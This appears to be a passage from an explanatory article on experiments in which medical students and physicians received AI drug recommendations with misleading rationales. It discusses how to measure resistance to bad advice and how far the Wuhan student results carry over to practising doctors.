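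People with more expertise also start with more correct answers, so bad advice can reduce their accuracy more. Misleading rationales hurt accuracy most among students who had started with the right drug, but barely affected the primary care physicians' accuracy because they were rarely right about the photographs. Comparing only the fall in accuracy would make the physicians seem far better at resisting bad advice. Relative self-reliance would be a fairer measure because it counts only cases where the person started with the right answer.

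Medical students are a reasonable stand-in for junior doctors on questions that depend on textbook knowledge, but a poor one for doctors who know their patients. In the Wuhan experiment, the written questions contained all the relevant information, so students could not notice that a patient looked worse than his test results or telephone his pharmacist. They also knew that every question had one correct answer among five, and they could not postpone a decision.

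Practising doctors may do worse than the students in other respects. The students had about an hour for the whole session and earned money for accurate answers, while a doctor may read a rationale between two appointments, after months in which the program has made few mistakes. None of these four studies followed professionals in their ordinary work for long enough to see whether they keep checking the recommendations.
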